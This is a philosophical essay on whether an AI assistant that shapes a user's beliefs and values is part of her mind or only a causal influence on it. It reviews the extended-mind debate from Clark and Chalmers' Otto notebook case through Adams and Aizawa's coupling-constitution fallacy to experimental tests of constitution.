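# Coupling and constitution: is an AI that shapes beliefs and values part of the mind or an influence on it?

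## What would make a tool part of someone's mind?

Coupling and constitution are two ways a thing outside a person's brain can be related to her thinking. Coupling is a causal connection between the thing and her thinking, often running in both directions. Constitution means that the thing is part of her thinking, or part of a state of mind such as a belief. Philosophers of mind have argued since the late 1990s over where coupling ends and constitution begins, mostly using notebooks, pencils and computer games as examples. Some now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, including Oliveira (2025) in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*.

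Suppose Ruth forms her political and moral opinions by talking them over every evening with an AI assistant on her phone. The assistant draws on a record of their earlier conversations. In March, after a week of discussing rents in her city with it, she came to think that a rent cap would mean fewer new flats. When a colleague raises the subject in June, she asks the assistant what she had concluded, reads the summary and defends it as her own view without going through the arguments again. Without the phone, she remembers little more than that she opposed the cap.

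The assistant may have influenced Ruth, as a newspaper or a persuasive friend might have. Or by June it may have become part of what she thinks with, so that some of her opinion is on a server. We can't tell which from the story so far.

### Causes and parts

*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) explains how a pair of scissors cuts a rope by describing two blades with handles, a screw that joins them, and the sliding of one edge against the other. Together, these parts constitute the thing that does the cutting. A whetstone that sharpened the blades last week also affects how well they cut, but it is a cause rather than one of the parts.

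The hand on the scissors is a harder case. It squeezes the handles, the handles press back, and the grip adjusts with every cut. The hand and the scissors are closely coupled, but the hand is still not part of the scissors. It may well be part of something larger, a person cutting rope. So anyone who asks whether a thing is a part has to say what it would be part of. For Ruth there are at least two candidates: the thinking during an evening's conversation, and the belief about rents that she has all through June, even while asleep.

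Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, makes the same point with a diary. If someone takes his diary away, he will forget his engagements. The diary prompts him to remember, but it does not follow that the diary is part of his memory. Critics accuse defenders of the extended mind of inferring that a tool is part of the mind just because the two are connected. The defenders say their argument rests on something else.

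### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

That argument comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which starts with Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can check whether a shape will fit by imagining it turned or by pressing a button that turns it on the screen. The paper cites David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who measured that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 100 on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button. Players use the button to work out whether a shape fits as well as to put it in place.

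Suppose that a future player has a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The computation has the same structure in both cases, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull. Using that difference to exclude the button from the player's thinking would assume the answer. Clark and Chalmers therefore propose what philosophers now call the parity principle: if a part of the world does something that we would not hesitate to call part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

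Menary thinks the principle is about what a process does, and two processes can do the same job while working quite differently. He therefore rejects the common reading, which requires outer processes to resemble inner ones. On his reading, although Ruth's assistant is nothing like a brain, the question would be whether it does a job that counts as remembering or believing when a brain does it.

The Tetris case concerns processing. Clark and Chalmers use the story of Inga and Otto to argue for a stronger conclusion about beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking it up when he needs it. He hears of the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook, and goes to 53rd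 Street.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Most beliefs are standing beliefs like this one, which a person holds even when not thinking of them, as opposed to occurrent beliefs, which are in mind at the moment. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also had his belief all along, in his notebook. They argue that information counts as a belief because of its role. It is available when needed, can come to consciousness, and guides action, and the notebook entry does all three. They also describe a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook mistakenly says 51st Street, so he walks there instead. If he does so because his belief differs from Otto's, that difference must lie outside the head, since nothing inside it differs.

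The philosopher Gertler separates two claims in the argument. The first is that a calculator clipped to its owner might be part of her system for processing information. The second, which Gertler finds more contentious, is that a particular belief of hers might lie outside her brain.

The usual reply to the Otto story is that Otto takes two steps where Inga takes one. Before he looks, he believes only that the address is in the notebook; after he looks, he has a new belief about the street. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, answers that one could also describe Inga as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, as Otto, after long habit, uses his notebook. Menary objects that Otto does have to remember that the address is in the notebook, whereas Inga need not remember that she remembers. The strength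 of this objection depends on how habitual Otto's use of the notebook has become. If he reaches for it without thinking, he is close to Inga. Ruth, who has to think of asking her assistant, looks more like someone taking two steps.

### Trust, glue and past endorsement

Without some limit, the parity principle would sweep in far too much. Clark and Chalmers ask whether a person's cognitive state might be spread across the internet, and they clearly do not want to say yes for everyone with a computer. Clark therefore sets out three conditions that an outside resource has to meet, which other writers call the conditions of trust and glue:

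- The resource is reliably available, and the person typically uses it. Otto always has his notebook with him and will not answer "I don't know" until he has checked it.
- The person more or less automatically endorses what she gets from it. She trusts it about as much as a clear memory and does not usually examine it critically, as she would another person's opinion.
- The information is easy to get at when she needs it.

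Clark calls these criteria rough and ready, and he applies them to some examples. Otto's notebook and a brain implant meet them, but a book in a home library does not. Searching Google on a phone also fails, because people do not automatically endorse what they find. Other people usually fail too, but can qualify in rare cases. Clark and Chalmers imagine an unusually interdependent couple, and a waiter who keeps track of a regular customer's favourite dishes. A conversational partner could therefore meet the criteria in principle, though whether an AI system can is disputed.

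The original paper also noted that Otto had consciously endorsed the information in his notebook at some time in the past, and that it was there because he had. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief requires this, because people may pick up beliefs they never endorsed, through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, turns this hesitation into a dilemma. If past endorsement is not required, Otto already has a belief about the phone number of every listed person in the country. He meets the remaining conditions because he can ring directory assistance at any time, reaches the operator easily, and accepts whatever number he hears. Rupert reasonably calls this absurd. If past endorsement is required, outside beliefs have to pass a test that ordinary beliefs do not, which looks arbitrary. Conscious endorsement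 also takes place in the organism, so requiring it restores the boundary that Clark and Chalmers wanted to abolish and makes that boundary central to deciding what counts as a belief.

Rupert considers two conditions weaker than past endorsement and rejects both. Clark had proposed elsewhere that the resource be tailored to the person. Rupert replies that King Otto might order his subjects to compile a telephone directory for his personal use, and he still would not know the numbers. William Lycan suggested in conversation that the person need only have caused the entries to exist. Rupert replies that a single keystroke can create an enormous database. These examples were fanciful in 2004, but the record that Ruth's assistant keeps meets both conditions. It is tailored to her and her conversations created it, yet she may never have read most of it. If past endorsement is required, the summary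 she read and accepted in March is the only part of the record that could count among her beliefs.

Chalmers has since proposed, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, reducing the number of unwanted beliefs by requiring that people endorse information when they retrieve it, and perhaps reducing it further by requiring that they also endorsed it in the past. He accepts any unwanted beliefs that remain as a surprising truth.

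### Extended or only embedded

Someone who holds the embedded view can accept nearly everything in Otto's story and still deny that his belief is in the notebook. Rupert defines this as the view that cognitive processes depend very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on outside props and the structure of the surroundings, but stay inside the organism. In his example, a man wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He can find his friend by looking for the one thing that moves, without a detailed inner picture of the room or his friend's face. His brain has much less work to do because of the room's structure, but on this view the room is not part of his mind.

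According to the extended mind thesis, parts of the environment can sometimes literally be part of a person's mind. Defenders of the embedded view deny this, and Miłkowski and colleagues take that to be the whole difference between the two views. Wheeler illustrates it with a person doing a jigsaw puzzle, who picks up pieces, turns them and tries them out. If this is extended cognition, the cardboard pieces are among the "material realizers" of her thinking, in the same sense as her active neurons. If it is embedded cognition, the pieces may help her a great deal without being realizers of her thinking.

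*4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026) discusses embedded and extended cognition alongside the claims that cognition is embodied and enacted. All four views arose in opposition to an older picture of the mind. In ordinary speech, people say that a calculator or an AI system "extends" their thinking when they mean that they can do more with it than without it, which the embedded view fully accepts. In the philosophical literature, "extended" means that the tool is part of the person's mind, and even complete dependence on the tool does not establish that.

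Both views allow for heavy dependence on tools, but Rupert argues from conservatism that where the embedded view explains the facts equally well, there is no reason to redraw the boundary of the mind. He also warns that something can be necessary for understanding an event without being part of it. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Clark and Chalmers think the embedded explanation is not equally good, because it has to include the notebook in everything Otto does, which they consider as pointless as mentioning Inga's memory every time she does anything. Their case is strongest for someone who uses one resource for everything. It is weaker for Ruth, who consults her assistant about politics but finds her way to work without it, because mentioning the assistant adds information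 to an explanation of what she does.

The dispute is also limited to things a person uses through perception and action. Chalmers discusses Clark's character Diva, who loses the ability to do division through brain damage and regains it from an external silicon circuit connected directly to her brain. Leading opponents of the extended mind readily agree that the circuit is part of her thinking. They reject extension through the senses and muscles, so Chalmers restates the thesis as the claim that outside things can partly constitute a person's mental states in virtue of her interacting with them through perception and action. Otto reads and writes, and Ruth reads and types, so both are disputed cases. Chalmers still sympathises with the thesis but has doubts. He thinks the best objection is that perception and action mark the boundary of the mind, so anything a person has to perceive in order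 to use is outside it. He does not regard this objection as decisive, since a state beyond that boundary may explain behaviour just as an ordinary belief does.

### What caused an attitude, and what realises it now

Ruth's conversations have left her with a belief, a preference and a value. A belief, as we use the term here, is a state that represents something as being so and is available to guide what a person says and does. Ruth believes that a rent cap would mean fewer new flats. A preference ranks options. Ruth would rather vote for the candidate who promises to build than for the one who promises a cap. A value is a standard that a person endorses and uses to judge her own preferences. Ruth holds that nobody should have to leave the district they grew up in because they lack money, and if she came to think that her candidate's plans would drive people out, she would regard her preference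 as a mistake. Clark and Chalmers argued about beliefs. They mention desire only in passing, when they remark that the waiter might be a case of extended desire, so we need further argument to extend their conclusion about Otto's address to a value like Ruth's.

Each of these attitudes has a cause and a realiser, meaning whatever physical things currently do the job that makes it the attitude it is. One can be outside the person while the other is inside. Suppose the assistant talked Ruth into her preference between the candidates, and she can now state and defend it with her phone switched off. The cause was outside her, but the realiser is in her brain. Otto decided for himself to write down the address, but if Clark and Chalmers are right, his belief is realised by ink on paper.

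Even good evidence that an AI system changed someone's opinion is therefore evidence about causes, and doesn't settle whether the system is part of her mind. Nor would proving that the system was part of her mind show who put the opinion there, or why. The past-endorsement condition is awkward partly because it mixes these two questions, by making the history of a notebook entry relevant to whether the entry is a belief today. Clark and Chalmers saw this, and suggested either dropping the historical element or giving most of the weight to present features.

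They also asked whether Otto would believe a new entry if someone tampered with his notebook, and they declined to give a categorical answer to every puzzle of this kind. Suppose that in May a software update rewrites the summary on Ruth's phone so that it now favours the rent cap. She has not looked at it since March. If the summary realises her belief and past endorsement is not required, Ruth has changed her mind without noticing. If past endorsement is required, she has lost a belief and gained none. On the embedded view, her standing belief is whatever vague opinion she carries in her head, and the update did not change it. When she opens the app in June, though, she will be misled about what she used to think.

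## Does being connected to a mind make something part of it?

Ruth talks to her assistant every evening, seldom doubts its summaries, and would struggle in a political argument without it. These facts show that she and the assistant are closely connected. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that no number of such facts would show that the assistant is part of her mind. They call the inference from being connected to a mind to being part of it the coupling-constitution fallacy, and they think defenders of the extended mind commit it.

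### The pencil and the muscle

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, begin with a joke at Clark's expense. Why did the pencil think that two and two make four? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. The argument behind the joke goes roughly like this:

1. In the cases that defenders describe, an object outside the head has a causal connection with a person's thinking. She has it to hand, uses it a lot and trusts it.
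2. A causal connection between two things, however close, does not entail that one is part of the other.
3. So these cases do not show that the object is part of her thinking. That depends on what goes on in the object, and to judge it we need to know what makes any process a cognitive one.
4. Cognitive processes involve a special kind of content and follow special causal principles.
5. On the evidence so far, such processes occur in brains. They do not occur in tools, and they do not run across from brain to tool.
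6. So people who use tools think inside their heads, and their thinking interacts with outside processes that are not thinking.

The fallacy is concluding from step 1 that the object is part of the person's thinking. Someone could reject steps 4 and 5 and still agree that this inference is a mistake.

Their example for step 2 is the neuromuscular junction, where a nerve cell meets a muscle. The nerve cell releases a chemical that makes the muscle contract, but nobody infers that the nerve cell is part of the muscle, or that releasing the chemical is part of contracting. Similarly, a person could carry a rock everywhere, use it constantly and trust it completely without it becoming part of her memory.

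Menary thinks the critics are thinking of one-way influence, as when a diary prompts someone to remember, whereas defenders mean inner and outer processes that keep shaping each other. But even two-way influence doesn't show that the outer process is part of the mind. Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, give the example of the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip expands as the room warms and so switches on the air conditioner, which cools the room until the strip contracts again. The strip and the room affect each other, but the strip's expansion does not extend into the room.

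Adams and Aizawa accept the parity principle, which they take to say only that being inside the head is not what makes a process cognitive. They would agree that some people's cognitive processes extended beyond the organism if perception begins at the retina and surgeons could one day replace the eye's light-sensitive cells with synthetic ones that worked the same way. But they claim that pencils, notebooks and computers are not like those synthetic cells.

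Adams and Aizawa say that writers slip from claiming that something is connected to a mind to claiming that it is part of the mind, without stating outright that connection is enough. One of their examples is Clark's description of writing an academic paper. The writer's brain works in repeated loops with her body and the technology she writes with, and Clark concludes that the intelligent process just is this whole loop. Adams and Aizawa accept everything in this description except the conclusion. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2010), Aizawa complains that defenders of views like Clark's still underestimate how often they argue this way, although most people now agree that the simplest versions of the argument are fallacious.

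It is easy to make the same mistake about conversation. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs argued that intentions often emerge between speakers, and so are distributed across them. Adams and Aizawa reply that if I ask you to pass the salt, you may form an intention that you would not have formed alone. My request helped to cause the intention, but the whole of it can still be in your head.

### Two marks of the cognitive

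A stop sign means "stop" because people settled on that meaning. Words, warning lights and fuel gauges also get their meaning by convention, so philosophers call their content derived. Adams and Aizawa hold that a thought about a tree has nonderived content. It is about trees because it meets some natural condition, perhaps a suitable causal relation to trees, and not because people agreed on what it means. Philosophers have proposed several such conditions but haven't settled on one. Adams and Aizawa argue that a process must involve at least some nonderived content to be cognitive.

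They apply this to Tetris. The shapes on the screen are the blocks themselves, not representations of them. A player who imagines turning a block has a mental representation of it, while one who presses the button turns the block itself. Otto's notebook does contain representations, but they are English sentences, which get their meaning by convention.

Adams and Aizawa's other mark of the cognitive is the kind of causal process that psychologists find in brains. Weber's law is one example. The smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli grows in proportion to their size, so someone who notices a few extra grams in an otherwise empty hand will miss them in a full suitcase. People also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Notebooks and hard drives show no such patterns. Tools also vary widely, since people can make them from many materials and on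 many principles. Adams and Aizawa therefore doubt that a single science could cover brains together with tools as different as string, rocks and DVD players.

Clark thinks nobody can rule out such a science by reflection alone. The same kind of mathematical law describes the sizes of cities and the frequencies of words and sandpile avalanches, which nobody would have guessed by looking at them. Perhaps a theory of how systems store, transform and retrieve information will cover both Otto's notebook and Inga's memory. Adams and Aizawa answer that the possibility of a theory is not evidence for it. They add that a common description would not be enough, because physics already describes brains and notebooks in the same terms, and this doesn't show that notebooks think.

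Clark also suspects that the processes inside the head are varied. The processing that gives people visual experiences may differ in kind from the processing that guides their hands. If variety disqualifies brains plus tools, it might disqualify brains as well. Adams and Aizawa reply that a brain has many kinds of process but only a limited number, because an organism's genes and its interactions with its environment constrain what nerve cells can do.

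Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. They argued that phones, computers and cameras must process information differently from brains, because brains can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions and these devices could not. Phones can now do both. They could still say that phones do so in a different way, but they would then have to explain which differences matter.

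Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, presses this point with short-term memory. People can generally hold five to seven letters in mind. Adams and Aizawa don't say that anything with a different capacity has no short-term memory, but they do want findings like this to guide how we separate cognitive processes from others. Piredda considers an animal whose memory has other characteristics. We would surely still say that it remembers. She concludes that Adams and Aizawa treat what is typical of human memory as a standard that all memory has to meet. If remembering only requires the ability to retain things, as she suggests, such animals count as remembering, but the notebook becomes harder to exclude.

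### Circles on paper and circles in the mind

Clark's best-known objection to the first mark concerns Euler circles, the overlapping circles that people draw to show how groups relate. If one circle stands for Danes and another for musicians, the overlap, by convention, stands for Danish musicians. Someone can also picture the circles with her eyes shut and use them to reason, which is a clear case of thinking. Clark concludes that thinking can include items with conventional meaning.

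Adams and Aizawa reply that he has confused circles on paper with circles in the mind. The drawn circles get their meaning by convention, but it doesn't follow that the mental image does. Perhaps nobody would ever have had such an image without the convention, just as nobody would picture cars if nobody had invented them, but that explains how the image came about, not what gives it its meaning. They add that people who set up a convention need some way to pick out the sign. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but it can't decide what a certain pattern of firing neurons will mean, because nobody can identify the pattern without first working out what the person is thinking.

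Menary objects that if a driver's concept of a stop sign had no conventional content, she would not know when to stop. But a thought can be about a convention without getting its meaning by convention, which is enough for Adams and Aizawa's argument. They seem to have the stronger argument about mental images.

This does little for Adams and Aizawa's case against the notebook, though. Clark needs only the claim that some parts of a thinking process can have purely conventional content, as long as other parts have nonderived content. Adams and Aizawa had once written that it was unclear how far every cognitive state must involve nonderived content, and Clark took this to leave room for the notebook. Adams and Aizawa say they meant only small exceptions, such as whatever corresponds to punctuation in the brain's code, and that a process with no nonderived content still isn't cognitive. Whether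 Otto's case passes this test depends on which process they have in mind. The shut notebook fails because it contains only English, whose meaning is conventional, but Otto reading the notebook can pass because that process includes his brain.

### The notebook as part of something larger

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers the joke about the pencil with a similar one. Why did the neuron think there was a spiral? Because it was coupled to the monkey. The neuron is in a part of the brain that processes what the monkey sees. It doesn't think anything, but nobody concludes that it isn't part of the monkey's mind. Both jokes rely on the absurd idea that a single part could think by itself, and Clark never claimed that a pencil or a notebook could.

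On Clark's account, coupling can take an object that is neither cognitive nor noncognitive on its own and make it a proper part of a larger system that thinks. He agrees that not every coupling does this, and says that probably nobody ever thought otherwise. The conditions of trust and glue were meant to separate what a person's mind incorporates from what she merely uses. When Otto's notebook meets them, its entries are ready to guide his actions much as a stored memory would be, and Clark thinks a standing belief consists in that readiness.

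He adds that even his critics need coupling. If they found an object whose inner workings qualified it as a possible part of a mind, they would still have to say whose mind, if anyone's, it was part of. It is hard to see how they could do that without mentioning some connection.

Clark argues that Otto's case can meet the demand for nonderived content. While Otto reads his notebook, the whole process includes states of his brain that have nonderived content. Little happens between readings, but a standing belief consists partly in what would happen if the occasion arose. Clark imagines Martians with an extra memory that stores images of pages they have seen, all in ordinary conventional writing, which they can call up and read later. He expects us to count this store as part of a Martian's mind even before the Martian reads anything from it, and he thinks only prejudice would lead us to treat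 Otto differently. He points out that Adams and Aizawa's chapter does not discuss the Martians.

A whole may need a property that not all of its parts need. For example, a system may have to be capable of consciousness to count as a mind, but not every part of it has to be conscious. Similarly, a moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, but no one expects each part of the agent to do so.

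Clark's reply answers the pencil joke and shows that his argument for Otto did not rest on connection alone. But Adams and Aizawa had already considered the move to a larger system. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a person and her notebook form a cognitive system, but deny that thinking therefore goes on in every part of it. In an air-conditioning system, the air passing over the coils is perhaps being conditioned, but the current in the thermostat is not conditioning anything. In a sound system, the speakers produce the sound and the volume control doesn't. So both sides agree that a part need not have the powers of the whole. Clark uses this to argue that the notebook can be part of the system even though it cannot think, while his critics use it to argue that all the thinking can still happen in Otto's head even if the notebook is part of the system.

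The objection therefore now applies to the step from being part of a system to being part of a belief. Ruth's assistant would soon stop working without the cooling fans in a data centre, so the fans can reasonably be counted as part of the system she uses, but nobody would say they are part of her opinion about rents. The stored summary is a better candidate because it keeps information ready to guide what she says. But that reason depends on the summary's role, as the original parity argument did, and Clark has to show that playing this role is enough to make something part of a belief.

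Clark's answer to what makes a process cognitive, quoted by Piredda, is "that it supports intelligent behavior." Adams and Aizawa think tests like this count too many things as cognitive. They discuss another philosopher's example of intelligence, the ability to travel to San Jose from a place where one cannot see it. A person can do this, but so can a train on rails, a cloud in the wind and a ballistic missile. Clark can object that a cloud does nothing intelligent, but he would then need to explain what intelligent behaviour is without appealing to the kind of process that produces it. Such an appeal would give his critics what they asked for.

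### Does science need the distinction?

The philosophers of science Don Ross and James Ladyman object to the charge, though they are not especially concerned to defend the extended mind. They object because they think mature sciences do not separate what causes a thing from what constitutes it, and that cognitive science need not either. In their view, the distinction comes from picturing the world as a container of small objects that bump into each other, each of which is also a container.

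A blog post, *The Extended Mind and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2015), sets out Ross and Ladyman's example of water. Philosophers often say that water is constituted by H2O molecules, but according to Ross and Ladyman, physicists describe a process in which wetness, conductivity and other familiar properties arise from what happens at the atomic scale over short periods. On this account, it makes no sense to look for wetness at a single instant. In their economics example, an economist modelling an insurance market decides which variables the model will explain and which it will take as given, and a colleague with another purpose may divide them differently. Ross and Ladyman expect a mature science of the mind to treat the skull similarly, as a boundary that suits some models and not others.

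They even object to the thermostat example, arguing that the sentence "the expansion occurs inside the strip" can't be translated into physical theory. Aizawa (2010), in *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, replies that when the strip gets warmer it expands, and the room does not. He suggests that if the translation rules can't express that fact, the rules should be checked. He is surely right about the strip. But we can measure what has expanded, and no instrument can show us where thinking occurs. The example shows that the distinction makes sense without showing how to apply it to Otto.

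The blog post also objects that psychologists, who explain minds, may well need the distinction even if physicists have no use for it. Ross and Ladyman answer that other sciences have only borrowed it from the same misleading picture. This answer seems too hasty, because the blades of a pair of scissors are part of the scissors and the whetstone that sharpened them is not, whatever physicists discover about water.

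It would also be odd for a defender of the extended mind to adopt their position. Menary notes that they regard talk of the mind "extending" into the world as another case of the same metaphor. If nothing is ever part of a process rather than a cause of it, Otto's notebook is not part of his mind, and the embedded and extended views no longer disagree about anything.

### Outer parts that are unlike inner ones

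Other defenders keep the distinction between coupling and constitution but give up parity. John Sutton, a philosopher who studies memory, describes the arguments from parity as a first wave and proposes a second based on complementarity. On this view, inner and outer memories may have different properties and do different jobs but still contribute to one process. A notebook is useful partly because its entries don't fade or get mixed up with one another, as memories can.

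Menary's version is called cognitive integration. Otto's handling of the notebook and the processes in his brain and body are two components of his remembering. Neither is part of the other, but together they constitute it. Menary compares this to a simple artificial neural network in which an input layer feeds a hidden layer. The input layer is not part of the hidden layer, but both are parts of the network. On this approach, notebooks don't need to share the peculiarities of human memory, since nobody claims that they work like brains.

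But the embedded view also expects inner and outer things to differ and to work well together. Adams and Aizawa remark that a spinning bowling ball and the surface of the alley jointly knock down the pins, yet the ball's spinning does not extend into the alley. Menary allows that some coupled systems may not be cognitive, and says that the parity principle was supposed to help us tell which ones are. Anyone who drops the principle needs a replacement. Menary proposes practices with norms, in which people manipulate outer representations, correctly or incorrectly, to complete cognitive tasks. Long multiplication on paper would be a natural example. This is more informative than coupling alone, but using it requires already knowing which tasks are cognitive. Menary also accepts that critics may reasonably ask for real advances in explanation from a science of people together with their tools,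 which he described in 2010 as still in its infancy.

Piredda goes further. She thinks defenders should stop denying that they infer constitution from coupling, because their theory says that coupling can make something part of a mind. The two are distinct, but one property can still guarantee another. In an example she borrows from two other philosophers, having kidneys is not the same as being a chordate (the group that includes vertebrates), but a law of nature might ensure that every animal with kidneys is a chordate. She thinks the charge looks convincing only to someone who assumes from the start that a mind ends where the individual does. Without that assumption, we have to discover where minds end, and she thinks couplings are the best guide.

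Piredda needs to avoid what philosophers call cognitive bloat, the spread of the mind to everything a person deals with, so she adds two requirements. The coupling must be reliable, and the person must produce something that she then takes back in to drive her thinking, as people do when they gesture while speaking or write in order to think. Piredda also relies on a minimal account of what makes a process cognitive, which she takes from Clark. These additions are sensible, but by making them she concedes that coupling alone is not enough. Couplings can also help us find the parts of a mind without being what makes them parts. Piredda bridges this gap by saying that we should accept whatever boundaries give the best explanations, but Rupert thinks the best explanations leave the boundary where it was.

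### Explaining the same facts with less

Rupert argued from conservatism that we have no reason to redraw the boundary of the mind if the embedded view explains the facts equally well. He also thinks redrawing it has drawbacks.

Rupert thinks outer records differ so much from inner memories that scientists should treat them as distinct kinds. In human memory, for example, old learning interferes with new learning, and people remember more when they can group items into chunks. A psychologist who classed outer records and inner memories together would still have to state these findings about inner memories alone. Menary's functional reading of the parity principle answers the charge of false resemblance, but it doesn't show what a psychologist would gain from the broader category.

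Rupert also asks what psychologists would study if minds kept gaining and losing parts. To explain how a child of two develops into a child of five, they need an individual who lasts, but a child with a crayon may be a coupled system for only ten minutes. Menary answers with the example of a spider, which catches its prey with a web. The spider keeps its ability to catch flies when the web is down, because it can build another. In the same way, Otto has a lasting ability that he exercises only when he has his notebook. This is a good answer to the worry about short-lived systems, but it places the lasting ability in the spider, and someone who holds the embedded view would likewise place Otto's ability in Otto.

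Menary's better objection is that Rupert's caution about dependence should also apply inside the head. Philosophers have long argued that the brain realises mental properties because they depend on it in an especially clear way. But if dependence doesn't show that a notebook is part of the mind, it doesn't seem to show much about neurons either. Thinking also depends on the heart, and no one counts the heartbeat as reasoning. The brain has a better claim than the heart because of what its processes do, or what kind of processes they are. Rupert therefore needs an account of thinking as much as Menary does if his boundary is to rest on more than custom.

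Adams and Aizawa also need a criterion for what counts as cognitive, because showing that an inference is bad does not show that its conclusion is false. They have to rely on their two marks of the cognitive to place the mind in the head, and they concede that psychology has no well-established theory of exactly what constitutes the cognitive. They later defended their account against both Clark and Menary in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition* (2010). Clark's side no longer infers constitution from coupling alone, if it ever did, but it has only a loose test to replace that inference.

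The two sides could therefore agree about how often Ruth opens the app, how far she trusts it and what she says to her colleague in June, and still disagree about whether the summary is part of her mind. Adams and Aizawa would say it is English text that she reads and then thinks about, while Clark would say it could be part of what she believed before she opened the app, provided it was ready to guide her as a memory would.

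## Can an experiment tell a part of a mind from an influence on it?

Adams and Aizawa think we need to know what makes a process cognitive before we can say where a mind ends, but the two sides of the debate don't agree on an answer. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, proposes finding the boundary without that answer, using the kind of experiments biologists use to tell the parts of a mechanism from things that merely affect it. Kaplan suggests trying this method on Otto's notebook.

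### Changing the part and changing the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver described the method and called it mutual manipulability. He writes φ for what the suspected part does and ψ for what the whole does. An experimenter changes φ and looks for a change in ψ. She also changes ψ, by setting the whole to work, and looks for a change in φ. The method requires both effects, and if she finds them, she has good evidence that the suspected part really is a part.

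Kaplan illustrates this with research on touch. In the 1960s, Mountcastle and his colleagues vibrated the skin of monkeys and found nerve cells in the brain that fired in time with the vibrations. In 1998, another group trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one of the vibrations with electrical pulses sent straight to those cells. The monkeys judged as well as before. So using the sense of touch changes the cells' activity, and stimulating the cells directly can replace a vibration on the skin.

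Background conditions pass only half of the test. People reach for things differently when gravity is twice or half its normal strength, but reaching doesn't change gravity. A gecko climbs using weak forces between the wall and millions of tiny hairs on its feet. Researchers changed the strength of the grip by altering the surface, but gripping doesn't change the wall, so Kaplan counts the wall as background. A tuna, by contrast, makes small whirlpools as it swims and uses them to go faster than it could with its muscles alone. Kaplan accepts these whirlpools as part of an extended swimming mechanism.

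A copying task comes closer to thinking. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) asked people to reproduce a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen by dragging blocks into place with a mouse. People usually looked at the pattern twice for each block, once before picking it up and again before putting it down, apparently to get the colour first and the position later rather than memorise both in one look. When the experimenters made them keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long. Kaplan thinks the eye movements may well be part of how people do the task, because the task changed them and stopping them changed the performance.

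### The notebook, the assistant and the uncle

Otto's notebook easily passes the first half of the test. If someone replaces "53rd Street" in it with "56th Street", Otto goes to 56th Street. For the other half, Kaplan expects that Otto, given things to remember, would write in the notebook and revise what is there. He calls this result provisional because it rests on a thought experiment. Another weakness is that the notebook passes only if the task includes writing. When Otto hears of the exhibition and looks up the address, he leaves the page unchanged, as the gecko does the wall.

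Ruth's assistant does better. If a software update reversed its summary of her views on rents, she might well defend the cap to her colleague. And if someone sets her thinking about rents, she types questions, and the assistant produces new text and adds to its record of her. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* proposes experiments of this kind, in which researchers would alter a language model's memory, context or training and look for changes in a person's reasoning, then alter the person's goals or prompts and look for changes in the model. The proposal includes no results, but it is hard to imagine a chatbot failing such a test.

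A trusted newspaper also passes the first half of the test, because a different article would have left Ruth with a different opinion. A printed newspaper fails the second half, because her thinking doesn't change the print, but a news app that rearranges its front page according to what she reads passes both. So does a human adviser. Suppose Ruth rings her uncle, a retired town planner, instead of asking the assistant. If he had changed his mind about rent caps, she would probably have changed hers, and her questions change what he thinks about and says. By this test, each is part of the other's thinking. Clark and Chalmers allowed something like this for an unusually interdependent couple, but under this test it would be true of most good conversations.

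Miłkowski and colleagues point out that a mechanism is always a mechanism of some phenomenon. The result may be correct that Ruth and her uncle are both parts of whatever produces their conversation, but it doesn't follow that he is part of whatever produces her opinion. The experimenter has to choose which phenomenon to explain before she starts, and defenders and opponents of the extended mind will choose differently.

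The method also requires an ongoing activity. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich compare a mechanism without its activity to a stopped clock, whose parts we can pick out only by thinking of it running. An experiment of this kind could therefore provide evidence about Ruth's evening conversations, but much less about the belief she has in June while she is asleep, which is the kind Otto's story was about.

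### Nobody can change a whole and leave its parts alone

The test may not be able to distinguish a whole and its part from two separate things that affect each other. In Adams and Aizawa's thermostat example, the metal strip and the room would pass, although the expansion happens only in the strip. Craver's own version of the test also requires the suspected component to lie within the whole in space and time, a condition Kaplan left out. If we put it back, we have to know whether the notebook lies within Otto's remembering before we can run the test, and that is what the two sides disagree about.

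Baumgartner and Wilutzky raise a more technical objection in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* Craver wanted the interventions in his test to be ideal in the philosopher James Woodward's sense, which means that an intervention on one thing may affect a second thing only through the first. For example, a researcher testing whether a pill lowers blood pressure must not give it with a soothing talk, because the talk might lower blood pressure by itself.

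No experiment can meet this requirement for a whole and its parts. We can't change someone's thinking without changing at least some of what it consists of, just as we can't change the shape of a sandcastle without moving sand. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed because it directly affects the parts as well as the whole.

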